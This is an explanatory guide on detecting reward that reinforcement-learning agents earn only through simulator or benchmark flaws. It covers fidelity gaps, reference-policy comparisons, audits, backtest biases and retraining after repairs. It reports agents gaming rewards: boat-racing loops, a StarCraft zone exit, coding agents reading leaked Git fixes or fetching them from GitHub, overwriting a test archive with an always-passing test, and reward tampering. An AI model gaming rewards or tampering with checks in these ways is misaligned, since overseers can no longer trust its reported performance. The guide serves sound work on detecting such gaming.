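# How to detect reward that an agent earns only because its training simulator is wrong

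## What it means to profit from a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it shifts toward behavior that earns more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a policy's return is its average total reward per episode.

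Learning this way takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad. A robot learning to walk can break when it falls, and an agent learning to handle refunds can lose money through its mistakes. Engineers therefore do most of the training in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment. The simulator may be a physics engine, a set of mock software tools, or a language model playing a customer. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the shortage of real-world data and the harm done by bad actions as the main reasons for training in simulation. Deployment is the real setting in which the trained agent will work.

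Traders also test policies in simulation. A trading strategy is a policy, and its profit is the reward. Before risking any money, a trader runs the strategy on historical prices to see what it would have earned, which is called a backtest. A simple backtest assumes that every order would have gone through at the recorded price and that placing the order would not have moved the price. Some strategies appear profitable only because of these assumptions. For example, a strategy may seem to make money by buying large amounts of a thinly traded share at a price at which only a few shares could have been bought that day.

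Every simulator has errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces them to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, poor estimates of quantities such as friction, and the division of continuous time into steps. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so if an error produces reward, the policy learns to exploit it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, for example, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that virtual robots had learned to slide along walls that stop a real one. Muratore and colleagues cite a general hypothesis from Koos and colleagues (2010) that the best solutions found in simulation often rely on the phenomena it simulates poorly.

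### The fidelity gap and its four sources

A policy's fidelity gap is its true average return in the simulator minus its true average return in deployment:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J$ is its return. "True" means the average over infinitely many episodes, which can't be observed. Roboticists have long called this difference the "sim-to-real gap", and Da and colleagues define it for any performance measure that is computed the same way in simulation and in reality.

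Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the definition to agents built on large language models, which read text and act by calling tools such as a database or a booking system. They argue that developers have treated the unreliability of these agents as a new problem, though roboticists have long faced the same one, and that the roboticists' remedies are worth trying. The paper is a research agenda, so its case rests on analogy and on other people's experiments. Its checklist covers four things that can differ between a simulator and deployment: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the environment responds (the transitions) and the reward.

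**Observations.** A policy may get better information in simulation than in the real world. The navigation task that Kadian and colleagues studied gives the simulated robot a perfect GPS and compass, and no such instrument exists indoors. On their real robot, position estimates from the wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimeters, and the robot has to stop within half that distance of its goal to succeed. They replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimeters. Similarly, the self-driving policy in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trains on a complete bird's-eye view of the road that only the simulator can supply.

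For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of users who write in languages other than English. The model understands the request and picks the right tool, but then copies a Chinese or Hindi word into a field where the software expects English, and the call fails. Error rates rose from 13.5 percent in English to 28.5 percent in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5 to 46.5 percent for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text online, than in Chinese. That fits the diagnosis that comprehension was not the main difficulty.

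**Actions.** Simulators tend to carry out actions exactly as ordered. In the standard version of the same navigation task, a command to turn 30 degrees turns the robot exactly 30 degrees. When Kadian and colleagues added movement errors measured on the real robot, identical lists of commands ended in widely different places. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, where the problem is clutter. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 22 kinds of disturbance, each tied to a bug report or a published study. In one of the bug reports, two tool servers offered tools with the same name, and the software running the agent froze. A simulator with one clearly labeled tool per job never produces that situation.

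**Transitions.** The simulator behind *PGDG* (2026), a project on two-armed robots, treats a cardboard box as rigid. Real cardboard compresses under a gripper and its edges round off, so the box slips. Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure on the hardware. For a software agent, a similar simulator error is a tool that never times out. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of an agent's first tool call with an error message, and accuracy fell by roughly 30 percent.

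When an agent's job is to talk with customers, the environment's response is the customer's next message. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks where a language model normally plays that role. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, who volunteered their order details, stayed polite and seldom pushed back. Short messages made up 29 percent of those people wrote, compared with 1 percent of those GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

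**Rewards.** *Olaf* (2025), which describes a robot version of an animated character, compared policies trained with and without a penalty for motor heat. The policy trained without it drove a neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to save the motor. Rewards for software agents commonly omit fees and waiting time, just as that policy's reward omitted heat. Rewards can also misjudge success in both directions. In the customer-service study, people judged 33 percent of the conversations with full reward to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6 percent of those with zero reward to be successes.

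The four sources are hard to rank by the damage they do, because the measured averages depend heavily on which tests are counted under each one. Across 21 models, AgentRobustBench puts the loss of accuracy at under 5 percent for disturbed observations, about 30 percent for transitions and about 40 percent for rewards. The observation tests consist of typos and paraphrases, which today's models mostly handle well, but a switch to Chinese multiplied Qwen's errors by eight. The "reward" tests alter text about a tool's cost and speed that the agent reads before choosing, which could equally count as an observation. The four headings are therefore more useful for remembering where to look than for deciding what to skip.

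### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company trains a language-model agent to buy parts. For each order, the agent asks suppliers for quotes, then decides whom to buy from and how much to buy. Its reward is the dollars it saves compared with what the company would otherwise have paid. In simulation, the agent saves an average of $12 per order. A scripted buyer, a short program that follows the company's ordinary purchasing rules, saves $7.

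The simulator has three known weaknesses:

- It fills any quantity at the quoted price. A real supplier who quoted for fifty bolts may not have ten thousand, or may want more for them. This is an error in the transitions, and a close relative of the backtest that buys thinly traded shares without moving the price.
- Requests to suppliers are free and instant. Asking forty suppliers for a quote costs the agent nothing, although in reality somebody has to answer, and the parts arrive later for the waiting. Here the reward leaves out a cost and the transitions leave out a delay.
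- It models some suppliers from only a few past records. Its prices for them may be too high or too low. An agent hunting for bargains will tend to end up with the suppliers whose simulated prices are too low, so even errors that average out to zero across suppliers turn into apparent savings.

The agent outperforms the script by 5 dollars an order. It may have learned to buy well, but it may also have learned to place huge orders, repeatedly contact every supplier in the database and favor those for which the simulator has the least data.

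### Measurement error and the fidelity gap

The 12 dollars is an estimate, and it can be wrong even as a statement about the simulator. Write $\hat{J}_{\text{sim}}$ for the score that the company measured and $J_{\text{sim}}$ for the true simulated return, meaning the average over unlimited fresh episodes drawn from everything the simulator can generate. Then

$$\hat{J}_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}} = \left(\hat{J}_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{sim}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}\right)$$

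The left side is how far the agent's real performance after launch will fall short of the company's estimate. On the right, $\hat{J}_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{sim}}$ is measurement error, and $J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}$ is the fidelity gap.

Measurement error comes from noise and selection luck. Noise arises because a finite batch of simulated orders may happen to be easy or hard. If a single policy is scored once on fresh orders, noise is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. Selection luck is the part of a best score that comes from picking the highest of many noisy results, and it always raises the score on average. Suppose the company kept twenty checkpoints (versions of the model from different points in training). Each would truly save 11 dollars in the simulator, but each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 cents.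 The best of the twenty scores will then average about 11.93 dollars. If the company announces savings of 12 dollars and real savings turn out to be 6, about 1 dollar of the 6-dollar shortfall is measurement error and 5 dollars are fidelity gap.

Researchers in finance have studied selection luck for longer than those in machine learning, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is one of their corrections for it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a closely related problem in robotics called "simulation optimization bias", the overestimate of a policy's performance that comes from optimizing it on a limited sample of simulator variants.

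The split matters because a check that works on one term can leave the other unchanged. Discounting the best score for the number of attempts removes selection luck but doesn't fix the error with the bolts. Running a million more simulated orders reduces the noise, but the result still estimates reward in the simulator rather than in deployment. Testing on environments kept out of training corrects for luck with the environments the engineers used, but if the withheld environments come from the same simulator, they share its errors. To address the fidelity gap, engineers have to change the simulator or distrust parts of it: audit it for flaws, repair the suspected ones, add missing penalties to the reward, set aside situations it models badly, and test any component that is itself a learned model. Only a trial in deployment measures $J_{\text{real}}$, and that measurement is also noisy.

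### Why a gap alone does not prove exploitation

Suppose the company has dealt with measurement error and still finds a large fidelity gap. The obvious reading is that the agent exploited the simulator. The customer-service study shows why that may be wrong. Success there was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people, yet the researchers ran one fixed agent throughout and did not train it against any of the simulators they compared. Real customers were simply harder to serve. (Four models specially trained to imitate users or humanlike conversation produced lower success rates than people did, apparently because they were bad at following the role-play instructions. An unrealistic simulator need not be an easy one.)

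A simulator's errors can also lower an agent's reward, which makes the gap negative. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of benchmarks for simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm puts a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine sometimes registered an overlap of about two centimeters between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. It then corrected the overlap within a single time step by throwing the can out of the basket, in one case at 22 meters per second. The benchmark counted this as a failure. On the five worst-affected tasks, a model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes with the fault repaired, compared with 89 with the fault in place.

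The same fault also caused some successes, since a thrown can may land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed LingBot-VA's affected episodes on these tasks with the push limited, 21 of 40 failures became successes and 10 of 19 successes became failures. The average gap hides most of these changes because those in opposite directions cancel out.

The benchmark's scripted expert helped show that the policies were not at fault. The expert works from the exact positions of all objects, so poor perception cannot explain its failures. It failed in 22 starting scenes of the can task; 16 of those runs contained an ejection, and 13 succeeded once the researchers limited the push. Without a second policy for comparison, anyone looking only at scores would have attributed the failures to LingBot-VA.

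A comparison of this kind is the basis of the excess gap. Choose a reference policy $\pi_0$, a simple or trusted policy that does not use the suspected flaw, and subtract its fidelity gap from the agent's:

$$E(\pi) = G(\pi) - G(\pi_0) = \left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0)\right] - \left[J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_0)\right]$$

Rearranging the terms gives the right-hand form, which is easier to interpret. The excess gap is the part of the agent's simulated lead over the reference that does not appear in deployment. Economists call this kind of quantity a difference in differences.

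Ignoring measurement error, if the purchasing agent saves 8 dollars per order in deployment and the scripted buyer saves 3, each has a fidelity gap of 4 dollars and the excess gap is zero. Real purchasing is harder than the simulation for both buyers, and the agent's 5-dollar lead is genuine. If both instead save 6 dollars, the agent's gap is 6 and the script's is 1, so the excess gap is 5 dollars and the agent's whole lead existed only in the simulator.

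The robotics project *PGDG* looks like a case of the first outcome. The slipping cardboard hurt performance on the hardware, but the policies trained with the project's physics-based data still beat those trained with a simpler method on all four tasks, as they had in simulation. Although the simulator didn't match the hardware, there was no sign that the better policies owed their lead to the mismatch.

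The excess gap is only as reliable as the reference. A scripted buyer that also places oversized orders will lose money along with the agent, and the subtraction will hide the flaw. If the script handles only easy orders, its performance will barely drop in the harder conditions of deployment, so the agent's excess gap will look too large. Even with a well-chosen reference, a positive excess gap shows that the agent depended more on the simulator than the reference did, but not which feature it depended on or why.

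### Bad reward functions, tampering and fragility

Simulator-only reward is reward that disappears when the simulator is corrected to match deployment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects such incidents, including a clear example from a learned simulator of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever completing a fireball, a weakness that monsters in the real game don't have.

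People often discuss cases like this together with badly written reward functions, which are a different fault. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. The game was working as built, and because deployment would be the same game, the policy would earn the same points there. Its fidelity gap is zero, so a search for simulator errors will not catch it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two faults as separate failures with separate diagnostic questions: whether the reward contains a loophole, and whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior.

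Whether a flaw counts as an environment flaw or a reward flaw can depend on how it is fixed. In a StarCraft II training environment, agents learned to run out of the zone in which they controlled their own army. The game's competent built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. The designers fixed this by changing the boundary rules, which makes it an environment flaw. Dharna and colleagues observe that it would have counted as a reward flaw if the designers had instead subtracted points for leaving the zone. For deployment, the label matters less than whether the built-in AI will be there to take over.

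*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the reward function mistakenly rewards bad behavior, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the stored number. The purchasing agent would be tampering if it edited the record of what the company would otherwise have paid. If it can edit that record only in the simulator, the fake savings disappear at launch, so they are also simulator-only reward. If it can also edit the record in the real system, it keeps reporting 12 dollars, and a comparison of recorded rewards shows no gap. The company therefore has to measure real returns using a source that the agent cannot edit, such as bank statements.

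Ordinary fragility is the hardest of these to distinguish from exploitation. A fragile policy does something sensible that could earn reward in deployment too, but it fails because conditions there differ from those in training. An agent that gives up after its first timeout is fragile. Adding timeouts to the simulator lowers its score, just as repairing the simulator lowers an exploiting policy's score, so by the definition above some of the fragile agent's reward was simulator-only. Further training distinguishes the two better than the drop in score does. A fragile agent can learn to retry and recover reward that was still available, but retraining will not help the purchasing agent buy ten thousand bolts at the price quoted for fifty. In AgentRobustBench, a small model trained on disturbed examples recovered about 27 percent of the performance that a comparable model had lost to timeouts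 and other tool errors, even though its training had included no such errors.

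## Auditing the environment before an agent trains in it

Engineers save work by finding a simulator's errors before any agent trains in it. If they find an error later, they have to work out which results it affected, and the agent may already have learned to exploit it. To audit the simulator without a trained agent, engineers list the simulator's assumptions, run a few crude policies to see whether any scores too well, and add automatic checks that flag impossible episodes.

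### Listing the assumptions

The list covers information, timing, capacity, cost and failure. An engineer reads the simulator's code and writes down what it takes for granted under each heading. Somebody who does the real job then marks which entries hold in deployment. For the invented purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

| | The simulator assumes | In deployment | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
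| Information | Its prices are equally reliable for all suppliers | Some rest on a few old records | No |
| Information | Supplier ratings are current | The ratings include deliveries made after the order date | No |
| Timing | Quotes arrive at once | They take hours or days | No |
| Capacity | A supplier fills any quantity at the quoted price | Stock is limited | No |
| Cost | Asking for a quote is free | Somebody has to answer | No |
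| Cost | The invoice matches the quote | Written quotes are binding | Yes |
| Failure | Every order arrives complete | Some arrive short or never | No |

The company already knew about the thin records, the free and instant quotes and the unlimited stock. It noticed the ratings and the missing deliveries when it wrote the list. Entries need to be specific enough that someone could show they are false, and "the suppliers are realistic" is too vague to check. If nobody knows whether an entry is true, it should count as a "no" until somebody finds out.

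Questions like these are established practice in finance, where traders can start from the list in *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026). It covers whether every input existed before the decision, when a signal becomes an order, how much trading costs, and whether the choice of assets relied on hindsight. For agents that use tools, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist that covers, among other things, whether data left over from one task is visible in the next, whether the agent can access the correct answers, and whether the environment depends on outside websites that may change. The checklist is for benchmarks, which test agents, but it seems safe to apply it to training environments too, since a loophole that inflates a test score can also reward an agent in training.

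### Running policies that should score badly

The next step is to run policies whose scores the engineers can predict. The usual ones are a random policy, a policy that does nothing, a greedy policy that always takes the largest immediate gain, and known-bad policies that each exploit one suspected weakness. If any of them scores well, something is wrong with the environment or the reward.

Suppose the purchasing simulator computes savings as the usual cost of an order minus the amount paid. A buyer that never orders anything pays nothing, so it is credited with saving the full usual cost. This mistake is in the reward formula and would persist in deployment, but testing a do-nothing policy still exposes it.

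Zhu and colleagues found a real case in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. The designers deliberately made 38 percent of the airline tasks impossible, for example by having the customer ask to change a ticket that can't be changed. An agent passes these tasks if the database is the same at the end as at the start. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38 percent, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o.

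A known-bad policy can score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any tasks. The benchmark's tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the archive's contents without the password and replace the tests with one that always passes.

Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and all ten had gaps in what they reported. The table lists some of the other effects they measured, including two in CVE-Bench, a separate case study.

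| Benchmark | Flaw | Change in measured success |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the array shapes or memory layouts | about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Agents can contact a server directly that only the hacked site should reach | 10 points too high |
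| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching, and a language-model grader that accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a desktop computer) | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The OSWorld result is a reason to include a policy that ought to succeed, such as a scripted expert or a recorded human solution. If it fails, the task is broken. Human solutions can also help test the grader. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes ("PRs") alongside the original human fixes, and would have rejected many of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

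The random policy also provides a baseline for judging scores. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation*, ran a strategy with random portfolio weights on 39 exchange-traded funds. It earned 23 percent over nine years of data not used in the design, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 earned 249 percent over the same years. Someone who saw only the 23 percent return might have mistaken it for skill.

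### Checking every episode automatically

Scripted policies cover only the behavior an engineer thought to script, but automatic checks run on every episode, whatever the policy does. Some check that quantities balance, such as that parts received equal parts bought and that the reward matches the money that changed hands. Others check that values stay within limits, including the best score any policy could achieve. The following Python function checks one order in the purchasing simulator.

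```python
def audit(order, buys, reward, market):
    # market: each supplier's real price and stock that day
    flags = []
    if sum(b.units for b in buys) < order.units:
        flags.append("order not filled")
    for b in buys:
        if b.units > market[b.supplier].stock:
            flags.append("bought more than the supplier had")
        if b.quoted_at > b.ordered_at:
            flags.append("used a quote from the future")
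    paid = sum(b.units * b.price for b in buys)
    if abs(order.usual_cost - paid - reward) > 0.01:
        flags.append("reward does not match money paid")

    # Lowest possible cost: empty the cheapest supplier first
    need, lowest_cost = order.units, 0.0
    for s in sorted(market.values(), key=lambda s: s.price):
        take = min(need, s.stock)
        lowest_cost += take * s.price
        need -= take
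    if reward > order.usual_cost - lowest_cost + 0.01:
        flags.append("saving above the possible maximum")
    return flags
```

Suppose the company needs 1,000 bolts, which usually cost it 12 cents each, or $120 in total. One supplier charges 9 cents and has 50 in stock. Another charges 11 cents and has 5,000. The cheapest way to fill the order is to buy 50 bolts from the first supplier and 950 from the second, for $109, so no policy can save more than $11. In the simulator, the agent buys all 1,000 from the first supplier for $90 and earns a reward of $30. The function flags both the quantity and the saving.

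The upper bound can also catch tricks that nobody anticipated and that the other checks miss. If the agent splits its purchase into twenty orders of 50 bolts from the first supplier, each order passes the stock check as written above. The saving is still $30, so the upper bound check flags it.

The stock figures must come from outside the simulator. If the function took them from a simulator that treats stock as unlimited, the lowest possible cost would be $90 and the $30 saving would pass the check. A bound that shares the simulator's assumptions can catch programming bugs but not errors in those assumptions. This bound also assumes that unit prices don't fall with quantity, so it would flag some real savings if there were bulk discounts. The check should be applied to each order, because an average saving of $12 can look reasonable even if some of the orders behind it are impossible.

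### Errors that traders look for

Three errors in backtests are common enough to deserve their own entries on any assumption list.

A backtest has *look-ahead bias* when a decision uses information that was not yet available. The leak can be as small as calculating a signal from the day's closing price and then buying at that same price, which a trader could not have done. The usual fix is to delay the trade. The supplier ratings in the purchasing simulator have the same problem. If they reflect a whole year of deliveries, an agent choosing a supplier in March can avoid the one that will stop delivering in August.

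*Survivorship bias* comes from data that leave out failures. If a trader picks shares from today's list of large companies and tests a strategy on the past ten years, the test will include no company that went bankrupt in that period, and buying shares after a crash will look safer than it was. A simulator built from a company's current supplier database likewise omits any supplier that took a deposit and closed. Finance researchers can correct for this by reconstructing the list as it stood on each date, including companies that later disappeared. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, also want studies to report what proportion of their data comes from such companies.

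Keeping hindsight out of a backtest can be hard even for a careful researcher. Gencay's stock backtest re-selects its tradable shares every 21 trading days using only past trading volume. But it draws them from a current list of 453 companies, only eight of which drop out during the sample. Gencay discloses this and argues that it favors the active strategies, which failed the tests anyway.

The third error, *unrealistic execution*, is assuming trades at prices or in quantities that the market would not have offered. It covers both slippage (the difference between the assumed price and the price a real order would get) and the simulator's unlimited bolts.

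Statistical tests can't be relied on to catch these errors. Gencay planted a strategy that could see the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) was 34.7 in the years used for design and 51.5 in the later years held back for testing. Holding all the stocks scored 1.15 and 0.60. The planted strategy also got a perfect result on the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the luck that comes from trying many strategies. The correction didn't expose the strategy because its returns came from the leak rather than luck, and the later years didn't expose it because their data contained the same leak.

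A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but a subtler leak might only make a mediocre strategy look good. Gencay's defense is to prevent the language model that searches for strategies from building one that uses future data. The model assembles strategies from an approved list of ingredients instead of writing code. None of the ingredients contains future data, and the model can shift a data series only toward the past.

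### When the model has read about the test period

Language models add a form of look-ahead bias that careful handling of the price data can't remove. A model trained on text up to 2025 may have learned what happened to a company in 2022. If a backtest has the model trade that company's shares in 2021, it can profit from that information, but it will have no such information about next year's market. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's simulator replays orders from 2021, the agent may benefit from having learned that steel prices rose that year.

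Kong and colleagues describe a second route, through documents that the model looks up during the test. Filtering these by date is not enough, because publishers edit pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages using later clicks and links. They cite a finding that searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Archived copies with reliable dates are safer than live pages filtered by date.

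The cleanest ways to keep the model's own memory from affecting the results are to test on events after its training data ends, test live, or use a model trained only on text from before the test period. The first is not fully reliable, since some models know about events after their stated cutoff. Kong and colleagues also suggest two checks. One is to change the company's name and leave the rest of the prompt the same; the model should not carry over facts about the original company. The other is to give the model scrambled or irrelevant inputs, which should not lead it to trade confidently.

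### How often trading studies make these checks

Yao and Zheng applied their questions to 30 studies of language models in trading and closely related tasks, and counted how many gave at least partial information on each point. Of the 30, 26 did so for the timing of trades, 25 for time periods or other controls on dates, 21 for a held-out test, and 18 for code, prompts or other materials. Only 14 gave any account of costs or turnover, and all 14 received only partial credit. None of the 30 described its costs fully enough for a reader to reconstruct them.

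Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance, including work that involves no trading, and counted how many discussed each of five biases. Look-ahead bias came up in 26.8 percent of the papers and survivorship bias in 1.2 percent, or two papers. The other 162 may still be free of survivorship bias, because a paper can avoid the problem without mentioning it and some financial tasks don't require a list of companies.

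*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on practice. Zhang fixed the questions and the list of 91 papers before any paper was coded. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 38 deducted no trading costs, 30 deducted a flat rate and seven modeled costs from data. In 51 papers, the test period overlapped the model's training data or might have, and 50 of those did nothing effective about it. Language models coded the papers, but they had to support each judgment with a quotation that a script could find in the paper. A second coding of 18 papers agreed with the first at least 89 percent of the time on each of the seven questions for which Zhang reports agreement. The papers came from one curated collection, and Zhang sells research tools in this area, though the data are public.

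These counts show that the evidence for many trading agents is weak, but they don't measure how much the agents' profits are inflated. Zhang tried to test whether papers that ignore costs report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers stated a usable figure in the abstract or conclusion, and just two of those ignored costs, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### Coding agents that can read the fix

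Software benchmarks can have look-ahead bias too. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, an agent has to fix a real bug from a public project, starting from the code as it was before the bug was fixed. The projects use Git, which records changes to the code, so if the agent's copy includes the later history, the agent can look up the fix. In real work there is usually no fix to look up, so reward earned this way is simulator-only.

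*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) documents such a leak in SWE-bench-Multilingual. The setup code deleted later history for Python projects but not for projects in other languages. When the researchers deleted the later history from every project and reran eight models on the 300 tasks, none scored higher than before. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Qwen's loss amounts to six tasks and could be chance, but that is less likely for Opus's loss of 24 tasks.

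*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent working in a version of the benchmark that kept the code's full history. The agent read the bug report, searched the history for the issue number with a single command, and found an entry containing the same change as the official fix. The standard version replaces the history with a new one containing only the faulty code.

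Other researchers have turned this precaution into tests. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which describes the same weakness in SWE-Bench-Pro, proposes running the agent once in the original environment and once in a copy with identical files but no later history. A consistent drop in performance in the copy, beyond normal variation, would show that the agent had benefited from the leak. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) checks the time limit automatically. It freezes each project at a cutoff date, draws tasks only from changes merged later, and counts violations. It found none in 200 tasks on either of its two projects.

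A check on the local history does not detect other routes to the answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes one such route. After Poolside cleaned up the local files, its agent tried to download the project from GitHub, the website where the code is published, and search for the fix there. Blocking GitHub was harder than Poolside expected.

### What an audit misses

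An audit can easily overlook a flaw that nobody thought to list. For the simulated can that shot out of its basket, few engineers would have listed the assumption "the basket's wall is thick enough for the physics engine", and an audit that listed only "contacts are realistic" would probably have missed the flaw.

Other flaws are too hard for simple scripts to find. A random player would be unlikely to discover the precise movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs in the learned version of Doom, and the leaked Git history doesn't help an agent that never searches it. If crude policies expose no flaws, that is therefore only weak evidence that a capable agent will find none.

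One response is to use a trained agent as an auditor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for faults in a factory robot's collision avoidance by training a virtual pedestrian, in simulation, to walk in ways that made the robot hit it. The best version caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test configurations. One of the weaknesses it exploited was a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners. It had less of an advantage over random walking in finding different kinds of collision. Across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, it found more kinds in four, the same number in four and fewer in one.

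For agent training, this suggests briefly training a disposable agent and reading its highest-scoring episodes before the main run begins. Random policies are still worth running, since a trained agent may settle on one flaw that earns reward and ignore the rest. The disposable agent will also be weaker than the final one, so high-scoring episodes still need to be read as training goes on. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, because they may have found a shortcut.

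## Repairing one suspected flaw and measuring what is lost

After an audit, engineers know which of a simulator's assumptions are false, but not how much of an agent's reward depends on each one. The most direct way to find out is to correct one assumption, run the same trained agent again, and compare the drop in its reward with the drop for a reference policy.

In the purchasing example, the company first repairs the rule that lets a supplier fill any quantity at the quoted price. It gives each simulated supplier a realistic stock, so a buyer who needs more has to get the rest elsewhere. It does not change the agent or the scripted buyer.

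| Average saving per order | Unlimited stock | Realistic stock | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12.00 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Scripted buyer | $7.00 | $6.50 | $0.50 |
| Agent's lead | $5.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Limited stock makes purchasing harder for everyone, and the script's loss of 50 cents is an estimate of that effect. The agent lost 2.50 dollars more than the script did. This excess loss is half of its original 5-dollar lead. Writing $J_{\text{rep}}$ for the return in the repaired simulator, the calculation is

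$$\text{excess loss} = \left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{rep}}(\pi)\right] - \left[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0) - J_{\text{rep}}(\pi_0)\right]$$

This is the formula for the excess gap with the repaired simulator substituted for deployment, so the company can calculate it without buying any bolts. If the repair is accurate, whatever remains of the excess gap comes from other flaws, such as the free quotes and the suppliers with few records.

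The company should run both buyers on the same orders in both versions of the simulator. Suppose savings vary between orders with a standard deviation of 20 dollars, and each of the four averages comes from its own 1,000 orders. The excess loss then has a standard error of about 1.26 dollars, so an excess loss of 2.50 dollars is only about two standard errors from zero. If all four averages use the same 1,000 orders, most of the variation between orders cancels. If the excess loss on individual orders then has a standard deviation of 6 dollars, the standard error falls to about 19 cents.

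Roboticists already switch simulator features on and off to see how policies respond. Researchers did much the same for software agents when they deleted the later Git history from a coding benchmark and reran eight models. Applying the full procedure to an agent that buys parts extends this work by analogy.

### Why a drop in reward is not yet proof

A policy may lose reward because it had adapted to a harmless quirk. Suppose the purchasing simulator always lists quotes from cheapest to most expensive, and the agent has learned to accept the first one. When the company shuffles the list, the agent's savings fall sharply, even though it could have found the same bargains by reading the prices.

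*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes robot navigation agents that reached their goal in 99.6 percent of simulated episodes. The same agents succeeded in 0.3 percent when their cameras and movements had realistic noise and they no longer had a perfect GPS and compass. This drop alone does not show that their skill existed only in the simulator.

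But they mainly lacked a way to tell where they were. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the robot's movement from successive camera images, and fed its estimates to navigation policies that had learned with a perfect GPS. The policies reached 71.7 percent success without retraining. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) then isolated the cause. An agent with noisy cameras and movements but a perfect GPS and compass succeeded in 99.8 percent of episodes. With a better movement estimator in place of the GPS, success reached 94 percent on the realistic benchmark.

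A repair can also block legitimate behavior, in which case the resulting loss is not evidence of exploitation. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and repairing the environments during the run. Some of the new checks rejected programs that agents had written honestly.

### Retraining in the repaired simulator

The next step is to continue training the agent in the repaired simulator and measure its lead again. A copy of the agent should get the same amount of extra training in the original simulator, or the company might mistake the benefit of more training for recovery. If the reference is a trained policy, it needs retraining too.

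| Lead right after the repair | Lead after retraining | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The agent did not depend on this flaw, or has another way to get the same reward | Test other suspects, alone and together |
| Shrinks | Returns | The agent had adapted to a quirk but can earn the reward without it | Replace the old agent with the retrained one |
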